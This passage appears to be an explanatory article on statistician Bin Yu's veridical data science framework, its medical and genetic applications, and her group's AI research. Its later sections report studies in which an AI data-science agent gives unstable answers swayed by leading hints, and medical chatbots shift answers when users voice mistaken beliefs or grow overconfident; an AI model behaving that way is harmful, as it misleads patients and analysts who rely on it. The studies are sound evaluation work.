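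Stability means that a conclusion should change little under reasonable perturbations. To test it, an analyst chooses a result to examine, a set of perturbations, and a measure of how much the result changes. Sampling uncertainty is the special case in which the only perturbation is a new sample from the same population. Yu and Kumbier extended the idea to the whole data science life cycle, including how the analyst frames the question and cleans the data.

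Yu and Rebecca Barter turned the framework into a textbook, also called *Veridical Data Science*, which MIT Press published in 2024 alongside a free web version. They broadened predictability to mean a "reality check" at every stage of an analysis. When there is no outcome to predict, for example, an analyst can check whether the results agree with what experts already know.

### The workflow

*PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) divides an analysis into six stages and illustrates them with a study of children's head injuries. CT scans can find dangerous brain injuries but expose children to radiation, so doctors want to know which children can safely go without a scan.

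In the first stage, analysts work with subject experts to turn a practical problem into a question that data can answer, then collect the data or learn how others collected them. For the head-injury study, staff in 25 emergency departments filled in a standard form for more than 43,000 children.

The next stage is cleaning and exploring the data. Some missing entries on the forms were deliberate, coded 92 for "not applicable", while others were probably mistakes. Some children had a coma score that did not equal the sum of its three parts. An analyst has to drop or repair such records, and under PCS should keep several cleaned versions based on different reasonable choices. In an optional third stage, the analyst looks for natural groups in the data and should trust a group only if it reappears in random subsets of the data or under other grouping methods.

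The fourth stage is prediction. The analyst fits several algorithms, discards those that predict held-out data badly, refits the others to perturbed data, and reports how much the results vary. In the fifth stage, evaluation, the analyst might show experts real results mixed with fake ones to guard against wishful interpretation. The last stage is communication, which includes publishing usable code. The head-injury researchers published their data but not their code for cleaning and modelling, so outsiders cannot easily assess the choices they made.

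A notebook combining text, code and charts documents all of this. In the format that Yu and Kumbier proposed, analysts

1. state the real-world question;
2. describe how the data were collected and where they are stored;
3. justify the cleaning;
4. show any exploration that influenced later choices;
5. present the models and perturbations;
6. explain what the results mean for the original question.

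An invented example shows how the prediction stage works. A hospital wants to estimate one patient's risk of being readmitted within a month. Some past records are incomplete, and the analyst could either drop them or fill the gaps with typical values. Trying three algorithms with each approach gives six estimates:

| Invented example | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
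| Drop incomplete records | 12% | 15% | 31% |
| Fill the gaps | 14% | 19% | 8% |

Nearest neighbours predicts outcomes for held-out patients no better than guessing, so the analyst discards both of its estimates. The other four estimates range from 12 to 19 per cent. If the hospital offers home visits to patients above 10 per cent, all four lead to the same decision. If the cutoff is 16 per cent, the decision depends on the analyst's choices, and the analyst should say so in the report. The range is not a conventional confidence interval, because it isn't guaranteed to contain the true risk with a known probability.

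Yu's graduate class in spring 2025 showed how much data cleaning can matter. Nineteen of the 57 students let Rewolinski and Yu use their cleaned versions of the head-injury data. Although everyone had received the same instructions and advice from an emergency doctor, some students kept less than a fifth of the variables and others dropped nearly a third of the patients. When Rewolinski and Yu applied one published decision rule to all 19 versions, the highest false negative rate, a measure of missed injuries, was more than seven times the lowest. The rates varied more between students than across resamples of any one student's data, partly because of a few outliers. Experienced analysts might disagree less than students, though teams of social scientists have also reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

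### Tests in biology and medicine

In their 2020 paper, Yu and Kumbier tested PCS in six kinds of simulation, each with 250 observations and only a few variables that had real effects. PCS compared favourably with two established methods in all six, judged by how many real effects each method found for a given rate of false ones. However, they designed the simulations themselves, and all six concerned the same type of problem.

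Their evidence from genetics was closer to practice. Iterative random forests (iRF) builds collections of decision trees, giving more weight in each round to variables that were useful in the last. It then looks for variables that often occur together along a path through a tree, and keeps the combinations that recur when the data change. According to Yu and Kumbier, earlier physical experiments had confirmed 80 per cent of the pairwise interactions iRF identified. This is encouraging, but the figure would be more informative if it were compared with the percentage confirmed among other plausible pairs of genes.

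In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to weak signals and used their version, lo-siRF, to look for genes that jointly affect the thickening of heart muscle. They estimated the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber from scans of 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Two conventional genetic searches reduced 15 million variants to 1,405, which lo-siRF used to predict whether a person's heart mass was high or low. Its predictions were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was more accurate than the other algorithms they tried, but still a very low standard for a reality check.

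The laboratory results are much stronger evidence. Lo-siRF had identified three possible interactions, all involving a region near the gene CCDC141. The researchers then silenced genes in human heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. CCDC141 interacted with two other genes, TTN and IGF1R, to change the cells' size in ways that the genes' separate effects did not explain. Lo-siRF had pointed to IGF1R even though the conventional searches had found no significant variants linked to it. The human data came from a single ancestry group, so the findings may not apply equally to others.

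Yu also helped simplify a urine test for high-grade prostate cancer. The existing test measured 18 genes, which made it harder to use in routine care. In *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 54 candidate genes and samples from 761 patients. They prepared the data in four ways, tried nine kinds of model, and discarded those that predicted badly. They then ranked the genes by how consistently they were important across the remaining models. The final test measures seven genes, one of which serves only as a reference.

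Two investigators, the only ones with access to the outside data, tested the finished model on 743 patients from another trial. Its AUROC was 0.784, meaning it would give a random patient with high-grade cancer a higher score than a random patient without it about 78 per cent of the time. This was 2.3 per cent lower than the 18-gene test, only slightly more than the 1 to 2 per cent variation caused by different ways of preparing the data. The trial is good evidence that seven genes are nearly as useful as 18, but weaker evidence for PCS, because another method of choosing seven genes might have done equally well.

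### The comparison with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the predictions of any model. In the simplest version, an analyst fits a model to half the data and measures its errors on the other half. If 90 per cent of the errors in predicting house prices are below $20,000, the analyst reports each new prediction plus or minus $20,000. If the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, then on average at least about 90 per cent of these intervals will contain the true price. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though the intervals will be wide.

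*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with intervals based on PCS. The PCS method selects the algorithm that predicts best and refits it to 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are new data sets drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. The spread of the resulting predictions gives a first interval for each case. The method then stretches all the intervals by the same factor until 90 per cent of the known outcomes fall inside. If two houses have intervals $10,000 and $40,000 wide, a factor of two widens them to $20,000 and $80,000, so the interval for the less certain prediction grows by more.

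All the methods reached 90 per cent coverage on 17 public data sets. The PCS intervals were 10 to 20 per cent narrower on average than those of two conformal methods, but only 5 per cent narrower than those of a third, which also uses the bootstrap. PCS had an advantage because it could use a different algorithm for each data set. Each conformal method used one algorithm throughout, but Agarwal and colleagues picked that algorithm using test results that a real analyst would not have.

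The benefit was clearer for subgroups. In the Miami house price data, adding a fixed margin to the intervals gave too little coverage for houses above 2,850 square feet, and stretching them instead corrected this. One conformal method also covered subgroups reliably, but its intervals were wider overall.

This test of PCS was narrow because Agarwal and colleagues used only the best algorithm for each data set and chose data with no missing values. Their intervals therefore leave out both sources of disagreement in the hospital example, which were the choice among good algorithms and the treatment of missing records.

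### Objections and costs

PCS relies on the analyst to decide which perturbations are reasonable. Yu and Kumbier themselves raised the objection that this makes results hard to evaluate. They replied that traditional inference also depends on someone choosing a probability model, and that such models have "little objective meaning" without a justification. Their remedy is to document every choice so that readers can challenge it. This is a reasonable reply, but an analyst who tries only mild perturbations will get a reassuringly narrow range of results, and readers need time and expertise to notice which perturbations are missing.

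A conclusion can also be stable but wrong. If a hospital systematically fails to record some patients' illnesses, every cleaned version of its data will have the same gap, and so will the held-out records. Data from elsewhere may reveal the problem, which is why the outside trial of the prostate test was valuable.

The formal guarantees are limited. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a modified version of their method achieves the intended coverage for exchangeable data. That version sets the stretching factor on separate data, whereas the one they tested uses the same data for several steps, which makes a proof difficult. The proof also concerns average coverage, so the evidence for good coverage in subgroups is only empirical. The reliability of the broader ranges proposed in 2020 depends on whether the analyst has included all the reasonable choices, which no theorem can establish.

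PCS can also take a lot of computing time and human labour. On three collections of images, conformal methods took two or three minutes, while the full PCS method took between 100 and 500 minutes. Shortcuts that perturb one trained network instead of training many took three to five minutes and kept most of the benefit. The human labour is harder to reduce, since someone has to prepare several versions of the data and justify each choice in writing. Rewolinski and Yu recommend stability checks as often as resources allow, so a small team has to decide how many are enough.

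In 2020 Yu and Kumbier called for more testing, "especially by other researchers". Yu co-authored all the genetic, medical and conformal studies described here, so they do not meet that request. Teaching may help the framework spread beyond her group. In 2025 a panel that included Yu discussed its adoption, and the Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education published the discussion in April 2026, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The exercise with 19 cleaned data sets shows that students can see the problem in their own work, but it does not show whether learning PCS makes them better analysts.

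Many of the ideas in PCS are old. Statisticians had used cross-validation and the bootstrap for decades, and other researchers had already proposed "multiverse analysis", which repeats a study with differently prepared data. Yu and Kumbier acknowledged this earlier work and said they had developed their stability principle independently of multiverse analysis. Their main addition was to combine such checks across a whole analysis, screen out models that predict badly, and require analysts to defend their choices in writing. Rewolinski and Yu wrote that "in hindsight, PCS is common sense" and compared it to a seriously ill person combining the opinions of good doctors.

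## What is her role now, and what does she say about AI?

Yu is now Chancellor's Distinguished Professor in Berkeley's departments of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. She also belongs to the core faculty of the university's Center for Computational Biology and is a senior advisor to the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, a Berkeley research centre that studies the mathematics of computation. Florida State University listed these posts when it announced her lecture there on 6 November 2026.

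Yu is a "scientific advisor" at the Institute, according to NISS, where she is a trustee until June 2028. A 2025 biography from the IMS New Researchers Conference also lists the Class of 1936 Second Chair, a named professorship that the newest pages leave out. According to NISS, Yu also worked half-time in Microsoft Research's deep learning group from 2022 to 2023, and she sits on the advisory board of the AI Policy Hub, a Berkeley programme that trains researchers in AI policy. The Simons Foundation's *Bin Yu, Ph.D* lists "responsible and safe AI" among her research interests.

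### Adapting and explaining language models

Training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that most people fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on examples of their own task. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to a weight matrix the product BA of two much thinner matrices. In a model 4,000 numbers wide, a full matrix has 16 million entries, while A and B together have 64,000 if the inner dimension, called the rank, is 8.

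People usually train A and B with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In *LoRA+*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) proved that no single rate lets both matrices learn efficiently when the network is very wide. Each output of A sums thousands of inputs, so small changes to its entries add up. Each output of B sums only eight values in this example, so B can take bigger steps. In their simplest model, the best rate for A shrinks like 1/n as the width n grows, while the best rate for B stays constant. Giving B a much larger rate improved performance by 1 to 2 per cent and made fine-tuning up to about twice as fast, with the same amount of computation. The theory does not give the exact ratio between the rates, so users still have to choose one.

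Yu's other recent methods aim to explain what a trained model is doing. Modern language models contain many components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. A set of components that together perform a task is called a circuit. Researchers often search for circuits by altering one component after another and watching the output, which can take hours. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method, CD-T. It splits the signal at each point into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part that does not, then follows both through the network. If the next layer turns the two parts into 6 and 2 and then adds a constant of 4, CD-T divides the constant in the same proportion, which gives 9 and 3.

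Hsu and colleagues tried CD-T on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. Its average AUROC was 97 per cent, so it usually ranked a head from the known circuit above one outside it. CD-T took seconds, while one leading method took hours. Another existing method was about as fast and only slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

CD-T needs access to a model's internals. SPEX, a method Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) designed to find inputs that act together, needs only the model's outputs. Their example is a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores the review 3, but −2 if either "never" or "fails" is hidden and 1 if both are. Adding "never" then raises the score by 5 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 3 when "fails" is absent. A method that scores words one at a time would report the average,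 +1, and so treat "never" as mildly positive.

Checking every combination is impossible for long texts, since 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter. It selects which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. With this approach, Kang and colleagues could handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding combinations could handle about 20. SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score inputs individually.

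SPEX still has to run the model about 20,000 times to explain one text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) produces equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many runs. It uses the researchers' observation that when several words matter together, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model and then reads the important combinations from the trees. The running time fell by less, to about a third in one test and a fifth in another.

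Yu does not claim that these explanations are reliable yet. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for grading such methods. The lowest covers basic accuracy and relevance, and the highest requires new experiments that confirm what the method suggested. Sanchez and Yu rated CD-T and SPEX no better than "partial" on any tier and gave neither credit for the highest. One problem is that a urologist may be unable to connect CD-T's circuits of attention heads with medical reasoning. Iterative random forests, Yu's method from genetics, did best, with "robust" ratings on three tiers. But Sanchez and Yu based the tiers on their experience with that method, so its high score is not independent evidence for it.

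### Hidden choices as a source of risk

Yu's view of AI risk grew out of her work on data analysis. In her abstract for Florida State, she wrote that judgment calls create hidden uncertainties, which "drive many of the risks associated with AI". A hospital that buys access to a language model depends on many such judgment calls by the developer, including what text to train on and how to clean it, and usually cannot find out what they were.

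*Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) examines this problem for general-purpose models that hospitals adapt to medical work. Analysts can check an ordinary medical model by comparing its predictions with what happened to held-out patients, but there is no equally simple check on a summary of a patient's notes. Hospitals also lack the computing power to retrain a large model and see whether a different choice by the developer would have mattered.

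Alaa and Yu therefore want developers to do more of this work. They say developers should publish basic information about their data, algorithms and criteria for release, similar to the disclosures the US Food and Drug Administration requires. Developers should also document their judgment calls, test models on difficult cases, and invite academics and members of the public to look for faults before release. Alaa and Yu suggest that earning users' trust would eventually pay off commercially, but they propose no penalty for developers who refuse.

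Rewolinski and Yu advised analysts who use chatbots to put the same question to several systems, reword it, and check the answer against a reliable source. Checking the source matters most, because chatbots are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake. They also warned against letting AI build a whole modelling pipeline at once. AI agents can now do the entire analysis, from reading the data to writing the conclusion.

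In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues used PCS to test one of these agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. They gave it 11 published data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each data set 100 times, under small changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as extra irrelevant variables or a hint that the answer was yes. It then did another 100 analyses after the researchers shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between the variables. A "yes" passed only if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the scores overlapped little with those from the shuffled data.

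Five data sets passed both checks, and Rewolinski and colleagues present the other six as cases where a "yes" lacked good support. But the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side in five of those six. Only the sixth, about schools in California, was misleading on average. Its mean score was 55.8, but the agent gave too many similar scores when the data were pure noise. The greater danger is relying on a single run, since all 11 data sets produced a "yes" at least once. Asking an AI how much the answers would vary did not help much, because its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual variation on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

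These checks catch a "yes" that comes from noise or a leading question, but they would not catch an agent that mistakes correlation for causation, because shuffling removes the correlation too.

### Green Shielding

Yu's group set out its approach to AI safety most fully in *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, April 2026), which divides the subject in two. AI Safety I deals with catastrophic or worst-case risks. Researchers often study these by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. AI Safety II deals with ordinary, well-meant use, where a patient might get a different diagnosis just by rewording a question. Green Shielding is the group's name for research on this second kind of risk. It eventually aims to produce something like the instruction manual that comes with other products, based on evidence about how people should use a model and when they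 can trust it.

They proposed three criteria for collecting this evidence: Context, Utility and Elicitation (CUE). Context means testing models on tasks people really bring to them. Utility means measuring what is useful for the task, which may involve more than whether one answer is correct. Elicitation means varying the questions in the ways real users do.

A pilot study showed why ordinary medical tests are inadequate. Without seeing any answer options, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 59.9 per cent of 949 exam-style questions from MedQA and 19.3 per cent of 921 from the harder MedXpertQA. With the options visible, it scored 82.1 and 23.2 per cent. Patients do not supply a list of possible answers, so the multiple-choice scores exaggerate how well the model would serve them. When the user expressed a mistaken belief about the diagnosis, accuracy on MedQA fell to 49.2 per cent. Adding an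 anxious sentence hardly changed the overall score, but 13.6 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong. Some of those switches may be due to chance, because the model's answers varied from run to run.

For the main study, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called HCM-Dx from 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Three larger models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, listed the plausible diagnoses for each question and marked which were highly likely and which were dangerous enough that a doctor should consider ruling them out. A diagnosis counted if at least two of the three models agreed on it.

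Another model rewrote the questions in neutral, third-person language. For example, "I'm terrified, my chest has hurt since Monday" might become "The patient has had chest pain since Monday". The table compares answers to the patients' own wording with answers to the neutral version.

| Patient's wording → neutral wording | Named diagnoses that were plausible | Highly likely diagnoses found | Dangerous diagnoses found | Diagnoses per answer |
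|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.6 → 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.6 → 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.7 → 3.6 |
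| Physicians (original replies) | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.2 |

With neutral wording, all five models gave shorter, more plausible lists of conditions but missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. Their answers also made more assumptions about the patient that the question did not support, and expressed uncertainty far less often. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of answers expressing uncertainty fell from 64 per cent with the original questions to 15 per cent with the neutral ones. This behaviour looks more like overconfidence, though Li and colleagues describe it as more cautious.

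They do not recommend either wording, because the right balance depends on the situation. A short list may suit a doctor who already has a few conditions in mind, while someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs to hear about the dangerous ones. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to consider dangerous conditions made it find more of them, but the average list grew from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4.

The effect of neutral wording is hard to judge from this comparison because the rewriting model was instructed to end every question with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and not to ask for a list of possibilities. A patient who had asked what the symptoms could mean was now asking for one answer. This alone could explain much of the drop in the number of diagnoses, and so in the number of dangerous ones found. A fairer test would keep the patient's request the same and change only the tone and the irrelevant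 details.

The reference answers are another weakness, because language models wrote them. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 50 questions and rarely agreed that a listed diagnosis was wrong. But they agreed that the dangerous list was missing at least one condition for 20 per cent of the questions, and at least one of them thought so for 56 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how little information the patients gave. A score of 33 per cent for dangerous conditions means that a model found 33 per cent of the conditions other language models had listed. The physicians' low scores are also hard to interpret, since doctors tend to name a few likely diagnoses and may have considered others without writing them down.

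Four of the five models that Li and colleagues call "frontier" were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. OpenAI released GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5-mini that August. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed in October and Gemini 3 Flash in December. DeepSeek has offered successive models under the name DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the name alone does not show how old the tested model was. Newer models may respond differently to changes in wording, and the percentages are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a leading model in late 2026.

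So far the group has tried Green Shielding only in medical diagnosis, and only with single questions. In a real consultation, the best response to a vague message is often to ask for more information, which this benchmark does not reward. Li and colleagues want to extend the work to longer conversations and to agents, where a small difference in wording could affect a series of actions.

Green Shielding also does not test deliberate misuse or AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Li and colleagues say their approach complements red-teaming rather than replacing it. This is reasonable as long as others do the red-teaming, because a model that answers every patient well could still help someone plan an attack.

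In these papers, Yu does not say how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is or whether she supports any particular law. Li and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act as one reason evidence about everyday use is needed, and Sanchez and Yu cite California's new AI safeguards as a reaction to recent failures, but neither paper endorses the measures. Sanchez and Yu do argue that people should be able to understand and challenge the decisions AI systems make about them. Yu's most specific proposals on governance are still the ones she made with Alaa, that developers of medical models make disclosures and that outsiders test the models before release.
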